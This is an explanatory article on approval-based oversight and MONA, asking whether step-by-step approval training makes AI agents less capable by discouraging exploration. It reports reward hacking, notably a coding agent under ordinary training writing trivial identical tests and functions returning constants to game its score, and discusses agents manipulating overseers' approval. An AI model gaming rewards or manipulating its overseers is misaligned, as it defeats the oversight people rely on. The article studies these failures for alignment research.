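# Does approval-based oversight make AI systems less capable by discouraging exploration?

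## What is approval-based oversight, and what would it cost to use it?

Approval-based oversight is a way of training AI systems in which an overseer scores each step by how useful it looks, before anyone knows how the step turns out. The overseer can be a person, a group or another AI model. The usual alternative is to reward the system for the result once the work is done. Some AI safety researchers prefer approval because it doesn't reward a system for plans that nobody understands. Critics answer that hard problems are often solved by work that looks pointless at the time, and that a system trained this way will learn to avoid such work.

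Here, "approval" means a score given in advance to a single step. A thumbs-up on a finished answer does not count, because the user is grading a result.

### One project, three kinds of score

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure changes the agent so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. The difficulty is delay: Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, treats the whole field as a framework for making decisions in sequence when consequences arrive late. Standard training therefore maximises a running total instead of the next reward alone:

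$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the present action, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the rewards that follow, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. An action that earns nothing by itself can still become more likely if it leads to later rewards, but the agent has to try it at least once to find out, which researchers call exploration. If $\gamma$ is zero, only $r_1$ is left, so any foresight in the agent's behaviour has to come from somewhere else, such as an overseer who considers later consequences when scoring the action.

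*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), describes a project that is useful for comparing the kinds of score. An AI has to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor some cars use to measure distance. It proposes to list the technical approaches and the cost of parts for each, then to search the papers and patents and group them, and so on through smaller and smaller steps. Suppose one of these steps is to spend a month measuring a cheap light detector that is much noisier than the ones in use. Suppose also that the noise turns out to follow a pattern that software can subtract, and that the finished sensor costs half as much as before.

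An outcome reward is given only when the sensor is finished, based on its price and range. Credit is spread across every step, including the month with the noisy detector and the steps that were useless. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, outcome rewards are reliable and hard to cheat when the check on the result is trustworthy, but they give only one number for a whole run of work and no direct information about which steps helped. Most developers of reasoning models (language models that write out long working before they answer) now use outcome rewards. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on automatically checkable answers as the dominant approach for such models.

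Process supervision scores individual steps, and the early experiments scored them for correctness. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, which could be a false statement or a move the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label steps positive, negative or neutral, and allowed neutral for a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. A reviewer who judged the lidar project this way would check that the parts prices are right and the noise measurements are sound. The step of measuring the noisy detector would probably pass, since it contains no error. But Uesato and colleagues labelled everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, so a solver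 that goes down a bad path, notices and backs out gets no credit for the recovery.

Approval is the kind of step score based on a prediction of usefulness. Before the month begins, the overseer estimates how much closer the work would bring the project to a cheaper sensor. A detector that is worse than the current one does not look like progress, so the proposal scores low and training makes the AI less likely to propose similar things. Nobody corrects the score when the software fix appears. Most noisy detectors are bad, though, and in those cases the low score saves a month of work. People use "process supervision" both for scoring whether a step is correct so far and for scoring whether it looks useful, so the two are easy to confuse, but the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the other.

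In *MONA*, a post about an approval-based training method of the same name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allow the overseer to know quite a lot when scoring a step. The agent may explain why the step is worth taking, and the overseer may run a prediction market or spend thousands of hours on research. The score must not depend on what actually happens after the step, or on step scores worked out backwards from results.

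An agent trained strictly in this way optimizes only for how its next proposal would look in an audit, whereas even a lazy employee, as Byrnes remarks, cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss. If the noisy detector eventually proves useful, that success does not reinforce the step that made it possible.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, proposed approval-directed agents in December 2014. Most work on AI safety at the time focused on how to give goal-pursuing machines the right goals. Christiano's imaginary agent, Arthur, instead estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

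Approval-based oversight was attractive partly because its failures are easier to spot. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur's work becomes careless too, and somebody notices, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the problem and resist correction. Hugh also has a smaller job than someone who must specify a goal for a powerful machine, since he only has to compare actions and can approve changes to Arthur's design as he learns more, including the choice of a wiser overseer.

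The ratings have to predict how good or bad each action will be, not just which is best. In Christiano's example, an AI called Arthur must choose between crossing a bridge and taking the long way round. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh, his overseer, knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the long way round has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. One remedy is for Hugh to deduct very little for needless caution. If he gives 0 to a fatal crossing but 0.999 to an unnecessary trip the long way round, the long way has an expected rating of just over 0.999, and Arthur takes it.

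Christiano also described a limit that is central to the later dispute. Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of them is less capable. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if they aren't. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both together. He expected approval to capture the benefits of goal-directed behaviour in most situations.

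In 2022 Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* developed this into a broader programme. Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit, placed AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust a system until its results are good. At the other, they trust it because they understand its steps, much as engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. For example, an AI business adviser trained on returns learns to do whatever looks good in hindsight, while one trained on a supervisor's judgement learns to do what looks good in foresight to a person with AI tools for examining each decision. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two ends.

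Ought preferred process partly for safety and partly because nobody can train a forecaster of thirty-year consequences by waiting thirty years for each reward. But Ought concedes in its post that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any one metric. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a system together to raise the final score. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and end-to-end systems beat them.

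### What safety it is supposed to buy

The danger is reward hacking, which means earning a high score through behaviour the designer did not want. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over many conversations and could learn to nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators score each action separately, a later change in users' tastes adds nothing to the score of the action that caused it. The nudging might still happen, but training would not reinforce it.

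The same reasoning applies to plans in general. An agent trained on outcomes can learn a multi-step strategy that no human understands, and when it scores well, nobody can tell whether the strategy is brilliant or the scoring is broken. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that rewards only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues accept that agents trained on approval will miss very good strategies that humans can't understand, along with the harmful ones. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer could not have predicted how good it was.

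Under approval-based oversight, an agent can still make a single step look better than it is. Byrnes expects the agent's explanations to gradually become more manipulative towards the auditors, though he considers this much less dangerous than an agent learning to seek power in the world.

### Competitiveness cost

A competitiveness cost, or alignment tax, is the capability that developers lose by using a safer method instead of the strongest one available. In Byrnes's example, Team A's chief executive insists on process-based supervision, while Team B's lets the engineers do whatever makes the most powerful AI. The tax is the lead that Team B gains. The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax* also counts extra developer time and computing. In its account, the tax ranges from zero, which leaves no reason to build the unsafe version, to a maximum at which the safe version has lost all its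 performance. The term is still loosely defined, and Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, found no mathematical definition of it in the earlier literature.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two kinds. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method to build a system without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), published two months earlier, distinguishes performance, cost and date, but Hubinger's two kinds are enough here.

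Step-by-step judgement is expensive during training. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels from people, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, while a program could check the final answers for free. It also requires expertise. A computer can score a chip layout by its power consumption and area, as Uesato and colleagues point out, but scoring each design decision takes someone who knows how to lay out chips.

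The effect on performance is harder to predict. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives a clear example of a loss. While training its reasoning model, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, because readers prefer that, and measured a slight drop in performance. Performance can also improve. Lightman and colleagues found that labels on individual steps produced a better judge of mathematical solutions than final answers did, so in that case the safer method also performed better.

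For approval in particular, Hubinger saw reasons on both sides. People often recognise good ideas they could not have produced, so a model trained to win approval might go well beyond what its overseers could invent. It might also learn to produce ideas that are compelling at first but useless in practice. If such ideas take years to fail, approval will look more competitive than it is. Hubinger worries about bad ideas that score too high, whereas the critics have in mind the opposite error, a good idea that scores too low, as with the noisy detector.

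### The charge

Their argument borrows from research on search algorithms, where a "deceptive objective" is a measure of progress whose improvement leads the search away from the solution, without anybody lying. Applied to approval, it makes two claims:

1. Approval steers systems off productive detours, that is, off steps that do not look like progress but lead to a better result.
2. This leaves those systems less capable than systems under less supervision.

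Approval-based oversight can discourage exploration without making a system less capable. The overseer might block the noisy detector along with forty useless detours, and the time saved might be worth more than the detector. There might also be another route to a cheap sensor that looks sensible at every step. A system can also fall behind for other reasons, such as too few labels or an overseer who gets the metallurgy wrong. A gap in final performance is therefore weak evidence that oversight discouraged exploration, and a drop in the variety of things a system tries is weak evidence that oversight made it less capable.

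Training a model to imitate people is different from scoring the steps it proposes, but DeepSeek's work shows how easily the two can be confused. The laboratory rewarded its experimental model R1-Zero only for correct final answers and a prescribed format. It also skipped the usual first stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, on the hypothesis that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The model became very good at mathematics. The hypothesis was about worked examples, so this result doesn't show that scoring a model's own steps limits exploration. DeepSeek also rejected learned scorers for reasoning tasks, including those that grade steps, but the reasons it gave were reward hacking and the extra resources and complexity of retraining the scorers, not lost exploration.

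A fair test of the first claim would train the same agent on the same task, once with approval and once with an outcome reward, and count the productive detours each version takes. Testing the second claim requires a measure of success that neither version was trained on, because an agent that has learned to game its outcome reward will look more capable than it is when judged by that reward.

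## When does an approval score lead a learner away from the goal?

The idea of a deceptive objective comes from evolutionary computation. An evolutionary program creates a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best ones for the next round. The score, or fitness, usually measures how close a candidate comes to the goal. Many of these programs also combine parts of good candidates. In 1987, David Goldberg called a problem deceptive if the parts that score well do not combine into the best solution.

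Three switches are enough to create a problem of this kind. Suppose the score is 10 with all three on, 8 with all three off, 6 with one on and 3 with two on. With the first switch off, the average score over the four settings of the other two is 5.75. With it on, the average is 5.5. A program that goes by averages therefore turns the first switch off, and it turns the other two off for the same reason. Looking at pairs leads to the same choice, since the score averages 7 when any two switches are both off and 6.5 when they are both on. A program that starts with all three off, at a score of 8, and flips one switch at a time has to pass through scores of 6 and 3 to reach 10.

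*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes a disagreement over how much deception matters. Some researchers thought the field overemphasized it, while Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging. Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition than Goldberg's, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary program that follows the score will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This definition covers more cases, but it can't explain why a search failed, because it uses that failure to classify the problem as deceptive. They give the everyday example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck.

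### Distance and novelty in a maze

To test the idea, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had a fixed time to drive through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into steering. The evolutionary program, called NEAT, began with small networks and added connections over time. It ran with three kinds of score:

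- Distance: a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line through the walls.
- Novelty: a robot scored higher the further it finished from where other robots had finished. The goal played no part in the score.
- Random: the program handed out scores regardless of what the robot did.

The novelty score of a robot that finishes at $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

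where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest finishing points among the current robots and an archive of earlier unusual ones. A robot stuck in a crowded dead end scores close to zero, however near the goal the dead end is.

Lehman and Stanley used two mazes. Both had dead ends leading towards the goal, but in the hard one a robot also had to travel through areas much further from the goal to reach it. They ran each version 40 times per maze, testing up to 250,000 robots per run.

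| | Distance | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average number of robots tested | 56,334 | 18,274 | |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, scoring by distance to the goal was no better than scoring at random. In the medium maze it was slow but worked every time, so a somewhat misleading score can still be much better than none. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls of the hard maze, so that robots could score as novel by wandering into empty space, novelty search solved only 5 runs in 100, compared with 2 in 100 for scoring by distance.

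The maze experiment is weaker evidence about approval than it first appears. Distance was a kind of outcome reward, since the program measured where each robot ended up. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise would not have drawn robots into dead ends, but it would have given the program no guidance before the first success. So the experiment compared two ways of scoring finished runs, and the one that did badly measured closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley also designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the success rate of 3 in 40 is not an estimate of the rate on real problems.

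A robot that gets past the first bend but finishes far from the goal is still useful, because a few changes to its network might produce one that reaches the goal. Scoring by distance eliminates it before it has any descendants. An overseer who judges steps purely by apparent progress would likewise reject steps that look unpromising but could lead to the goal.

### The condition for approval

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value of taking step $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the total reward to expect if the agent takes that step and then continues as well as it can. Let $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ be the score the overseer gives the step, including any immediate reward. Training steers the agent off a detour $d$ and towards a more direct step $m$, at a loss, when

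$$\hat{Q}(s,d) < \hat{Q}(s,m) \quad \text{although} \quad Q^*(s,d) > Q^*(s,m).$$

If an agent always picks the highest-scoring step, only the order of the scores matters. An overseer who rates every option 30 points too low doesn't change the agent's choice. The agent will also take an excellent detour even if the overseer scores it only slightly above the alternative.

An overseer can be right to rank a detour low even if it would eventually succeed. Suppose the month spent on the noisy detector in the lidar project would save the equivalent of twenty months of work if it succeeded. If 2% of such detectors succeed, the average saving is 0.4 months, less than the month spent, and the overseer is right to turn it down. If 10% succeed, the average saving is two months, and turning it down is a mistake. This also depends on the agent's abilities, since an agent that could never write the software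 to subtract the noise loses nothing when the overseer rejects the detector.

### A wall three squares from the goal

A small example shows how the misranking arises and what can correct it. A learner stands on a grid with the goal three squares to its right and a wall in between. The only way around is a corridor that runs two squares up, three to the right and two down. The overseer can't see the wall, so it scores its approval of each step by how many squares the step takes off the distance to the goal, measured as if the wall weren't there.

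| Step | Distance afterwards | Approval | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (up) | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 (up) | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 (right) | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 (right) | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 (right) | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 (down) | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| 7 (down) | 0 | +1 | +3 |

Under myopic optimisation, the learner values each step only by that step's own score. Going up scores −1 and standing still scores 0, so the learner stays at the start. It may go up a few times by chance early in training, but each −1 makes it less likely to do so again.

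If the rewards of later steps can reinforce the present one, the running total determines whether the learner favors the detour. With a horizon of two steps, the total is −2, which is even worse than −1. At four steps the detour ties with standing still, and at five it comes out ahead. In general, a detour that loses $n$ squares on the way out and then regains one per step needs a horizon of $2n+1$ steps to come out ahead. A project that looks worse for 20 steps in a row would need a horizon of 41.

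A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward, and the totals in the table aren't the only example. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem with two paths. A learner that looks one step ahead happens to choose the better path and collects 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and ends up with −91. Optimising over the full length of the task always earns at least as much reward as optimising over a shorter horizon, but a longer horizon that still falls short of the full task can earn less than a shorter one.

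Even with a long enough horizon, the learner still has to find the route. If it chooses each move at random from four directions, the chance that its first five moves are all correct is 1 in 1,024.

### Giving the lost points back

Researchers in reinforcement learning had met a version of this problem long before anyone proposed approval-based oversight. They often add extra rewards to guide the learner, which they call shaping, and badly chosen ones produce strange behaviour. Klassen (2016) retells a well-known case in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards its destination and lost none for moving away, so the learner rode in circles, collecting points on the half of each lap that brought it closer.

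Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extras are safe. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the bonuses along a route are added up with discounting, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After $n$ steps, only the two ends are left:

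$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In the wall example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. A learner that reaches the goal by any route collects 3 bonus points in total. With $\gamma$ below 1, a learner that stands still forever also collects 3, in ever smaller amounts. Because every course of action earns the same total bonus, the bonus can't change which one is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of extra reward can make a worse course of action score highest.

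With $\gamma$ very close to 1, these bonuses are practically the approval scores in the table. They don't mislead a learner that adds up the whole route, but they do mislead one that looks at a single step. The points lost on the way up are regained only on the way to the goal, and myopic training ignores everything that happens after a step when it scores that step. This restriction is deliberate, because it also stops training from reinforcing the first step of a reward hack.

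Suppose instead that the overseer deducts 1 point for each step away from the goal and never gives it back. Even a learner with an unlimited horizon then loses 2 points on the detour. If reaching the goal is worth $R$ points, the detour yields $R - 2$ and standing still yields 0, so the learner takes the detour only if $R$ is more than 2. An overseer who penalizes apparent setbacks therefore blocks the less valuable goals first. $R$ makes no difference to the myopic learner, because the goal is more than one step from the start.

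### An overseer who sees the wall

If the overseer has a map, it can score each step by how much it reduces the number of steps left on the real route. The start is seven steps from the goal, the square above it is six, and so on down to zero. Every step along the corridor now scores +1. The myopic learner goes up and reaches the goal in seven steps, so approval doesn't hurt its performance here.

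An approval score for each move makes learning easier, because the learner finds out immediately whether it picked the right one of the four moves at each square. A learner rewarded only at the goal gets no signal until it completes the route, and the chance of completing it with seven random moves is 1 in 16,384.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this as Theorem C.3 of their paper on MONA. Suppose the learner is myopic and the approval for a step equals the total future reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from the next situation onwards. Adding the immediate reward gives

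$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] = Q^*(s,a),$$

where $V^*(s')$ is the value of the next situation $s'$ under the best behaviour and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the situations that might come next. The learner therefore picks the step with the highest true value every time, which is what optimal behaviour consists of. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, reach the same conclusion from work on learning from experts: with a perfect estimate of future costs, a horizon of one step is enough.

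Farquhar and colleagues describe their theorem as an existence proof. It requires a lot of the overseer, who must know how well the problem could be solved from every position the learner might reach, though not how to solve it. In Go, for example, the overseer would need to know the value of Move 37 before AlphaGo played it.

Theorem C.4 needs a weaker assumption. Here approval is the reward that some expert would go on to earn from the next situation, and the expert may be far from perfect. The theorem guarantees that the trained learner does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, and it may do better, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert. To see why, suppose the learner chooses one step and then hands over to the expert. It chooses the step with the best expected result, and the expert's own step was among the options, so the expected result is at least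 as good as the expert's. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

The improvement can be quite small, though. In the wall example, an expert might go right if the way is open, down if only that way is open, and otherwise stand still. Reaching the goal is worth 1 point. This expert reaches the goal from the top left corner of the corridor, but from the square below the corner, where the way right is blocked, the expert walks down to the start and stays there.

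A learner trained on this expert's values does better from the square below the corner. Going up from there leads to a square from which the expert would succeed, so that step scores 1 and the learner takes it. At the start, going up leads to a square from which the expert would fail, so the step scores 0, the same as standing still, and the learner has no reason to leave. The learner can depart from the expert's habits when one departure leads to a square from which the expert would succeed, but this detour requires two departures.

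The noisy detector might well be such a detour. If the project's usual engineers would put the detector back in its box after the month of measurement, an overseer who values the month by what they would do next will consider it worthless. In the corridor, a second round of training with the improved learner as the expert would fix the problem, because the square above the start would then be worth 1.

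### How much misjudgement can cost

Real overseers are neither perfect nor blind. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give a limit on what their mistakes can cost. Suppose the score for every step in every situation is within $\varepsilon$ of the step's true value. Then an agent that always takes the highest-scoring step loses, compared with the best possible behaviour, at most

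$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

To prove the bound, suppose the agent takes step $b$ although step $a$ was the best, because $b$ scored at least as high. The score of $a$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ too low and the score of $b$ at most $\varepsilon$ too high, so $b$ is worse by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the agent makes an error of that size at every step from then on, the discounted errors add up to $2\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, which is the bound.

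An overseer with errors below $\varepsilon$ will therefore never reject a detour that is more than $2\varepsilon$ better than the direct step. If the overseer's errors are small, any better detour it rejects would have been only slightly better.

This bound gets weaker as the work gets longer. Suppose a project is worth at most 100 points and the overseer is never wrong by more than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, so that roughly the next ten steps count, the loss is at most 20 points. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a hundred steps, the bound is 200 points, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 to lose. Also, $\varepsilon$ is the overseer's largest error on any step. If the overseer is within 1 point on routine steps but 30 points too low on an unfamiliar one, which is the kind of step the critics worry about, $\varepsilon$ is 30.

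Bounds like this are often pessimistic, but Sun and colleagues show that losses of this order do occur. They construct a problem in which the estimates of future cost are off by only $\varepsilon$, but by enough to reverse the order of two actions. A learner that looks one step ahead then loses an amount in proportion to $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If it optimises over $k$ real steps before relying on the estimate, the worst case shrinks to something proportional to

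$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ falls from 9 at a horizon of one step to about 1.4 at five. A longer horizon therefore helps more when the overseer's foresight is worse. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added noise to the approval in a small grid world.

A learner can also fail completely while losing very few points, as Singh and Yee warn. Suppose the goal at the end of the corridor is worth 1 point and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The goal is seven steps from the start, so its discounted value there is $0.5^6$, or about 0.016. A learner that never moves loses only that much, even though it never reaches the goal.

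### Random errors and a bias against the unfamiliar

The effect of an overseer's errors depends on whether they are random or consistently count against unfamiliar steps, as well as on their size. Suppose a detour is 2 points better than the direct step, and each score an overseer gives has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. A second overseer has the same spread of random errors but also takes 3 points off anything unfamiliar, including the detour. The table gives the chance that the detour comes out ahead when training averages a given number of scores for each step.

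| Scores averaged per step | Random errors only | Random errors and the 3-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 44% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.001% |

A single score is nearly useless in both cases. As scores accumulate, the random part averages out, leaving the true difference of +2 in the first case and a false difference of −1 in the second. More feedback from the biased overseer therefore makes the mistake more certain.

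Averaging works only if the errors are independent. If an AI judge gives the same step the same wrong score every time, averaging its scores won't remove the error, and adding other judges helps less than it might seem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together were worth only about two independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Averaging also requires the learner to keep trying the detour. If a few early scores are low by chance, it may stop before the average settles.

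There is a good deal of experimental evidence on how the two kinds of error affect training, though most of it comes from outcome rewards. The studies in the survey concern language models that learn from automatic checks of their answers, and the checkers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the response, such as its format. For random errors, the important quantity is

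$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - (\text{share of right answers rejected}).$$

A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones gives right answers an average reward of 0.7 and wrong answers 0.2. The difference, $J$, is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained with an imperfect checker still learns in the right direction if $J$ is above zero, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, it learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to favor wrong answers.

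Experiments mostly agree with the formula. In work by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker gave reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, which puts $J$ at 0.2. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still raised its score on a mathematics test from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under a correct checker. But the formula doesn't account for every result. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

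The critics' case should be strongest when an overseer's errors are systematic, but the results there are mixed. An overseer who marks down good but unfamiliar steps resembles a checker that rejects a particular kind of right answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such checkers under controlled conditions. Systematic rejection of right answers slowed training but left the models' final performance about the same, because they found ways around the checker. For example, a model began to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English. Gupta and Joshi report that progress stalled only when the rejections covered a whole domain of problems.

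The comparison suggests that a bias in approval against one unfamiliar way of working may do little harm if the AI can reach the same result in another way that the overseer likes. The corridor round the wall is different because it is the only route, and the overseer marks down its first two steps. An AI that can express the same answer in two languages can avoid the bias more easily than one that has to choose between measuring a detector and not measuring it.

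In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, checkers did far more damage when they accepted wrong answers that the model could learn to produce. Training then stalled or collapsed. The equivalent error in approval-based oversight is Hubinger's worry, that overseers will approve bad ideas that look compelling. On this evidence, it is more serious than the critics' worry that overseers will reject good ideas that look bad.

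One finding in the survey does support the critics. A checker without an answer key wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. If approval scores follow a similar pattern, an overseer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how often the overseer would reject productive detours on hard problems.

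## What happened when agents were trained on approval alone?

The most direct experiments come from Google DeepMind. Farquhar and colleagues posted their paper on MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They built three small tasks and trained agents on each with either MONA or ordinary reinforcement learning. In two tasks the agent was a language model, and in the third it pushed boxes around a grid. Agents learned to cheat in all three tasks under ordinary training but in none under MONA.

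Besides approval, the agents received some automatic rewards, such as a score for the share of tests their code passed, so "approval alone" is a slight exaggeration. The difference from ordinary training was that later rewards had no influence on earlier steps.

### The objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it as well as its own, while myopic optimisation counts only its own. If a task pays out only at the end, a myopic agent therefore learns nothing about any step before the last. MONA makes up for this by adding the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In situation $s_i$, training pushes the agent towards the action $a_i$ that maximises

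$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. A single score can serve as both, as it did in the two language-model tasks.

MONA requires a small change to the training software. The agent works through the whole task as usual. The program then splits the record into single steps, adds any approval to each step's reward, and runs the normal update as if each step were a complete task. A MONA agent can still respond to the results of its earlier actions. If it had somehow spent a month on the noisy light detector, it could use the measurements in the next step.

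Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect on incentives in Theorem 3.1. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could raise its score by controlling that thing directly. They draw the task as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The action influences the situation, and each situation influences the reward at that step and the next situation. A control incentive exists wherever a chain of arrows leads from the action, through the thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's score.

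In ordinary training, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control everything that follows. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval count, and later situations affect neither. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later reward hack, but it also has no incentive to set up a later discovery unless the approval already reflects the value of doing so.

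The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem also concerns what training rewards, which may differ from what the agent does. A multi-step reward hack might happen to look best to the overseer at every step. An agent might also develop its own goals during training and take a step that commits it to pursuing them later.

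### Writing tests, then code

In the coding task, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models at the time. It read a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a function to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests. A test got full marks if its input suited the problem and its expected answer was right. Thoroughness didn't count, so ten copies of one easy test could get full marks. A program then ran the function on the agent's own tests and scored it by the share it passed, minus 0.002 points for each character of code.

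Suppose a problem needs a function of 200 characters, and the agent's attempt passes 80% of a varied set of tests. The function earns $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ points. If the agent writes ten copies of a trivial test instead, a function of 40 characters might pass them all and earn $1 - 0.08 = 0.92$. Both sets of tests earn the same reward. Ordinary training adds up the rewards for tests and code, so it reinforces trivial tests. Under MONA, the extra 0.52 points affect only how the agent learns to write code, so training does not favor trivial tests.

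After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a number-sorting problem by writing ten identical tests and a function that returned its input unchanged. Each test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. Later in training, the agent settled on functions that returned a constant. For the sorting problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less training reward than the other agent but did better on tests that neither had trained on, which are a fair measure of capability. A developer who looked only at the training scores would have wrongly concluded that MONA made the agent less capable.

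The experiment compared two ways of using an overseer's judgement. Both agents received the same scores at every step, including for their tests, so the results don't show how an agent would do with no overseer. They do show that an agent scored at every step can still learn a strategy whose benefits come later, as long as training adds up rewards over the whole task. An agent could learn to take productive detours in the same way.

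Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the MONA agent had ever tried the trick. Both agents tried it during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. A MONA agent could likewise stumble on a good long-term strategy and learn nothing from it. A researcher who counted the different things the agent tried would miss that loss.

The MONA agent also wrote more varied tests than the ordinary agent, although nobody rewarded variety. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. These habits probably came from the model's earlier training, and MONA created no incentive to drop them. So an overseer who scores only part of what matters may still get good work if the starting model already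 does the rest well.

The result is less relevant to the critics' argument because the overseer was effectively stronger than the agent, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in the discussion below their post. The critics worry about an agent that can see further than its overseer. Gemini had already had so much training on code that further training brought no improvement, so the researchers gave it room to improve by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. The copy of Gemini that scored the tests got no such instruction.

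### Deciding on loans

The loan task comes closer to measuring what is lost by using MONA. The same model read made-up loan applications, wrote a summary of each, and decided from the summary alone whether to accept the application. It was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor deducted points if the summary referred to it.

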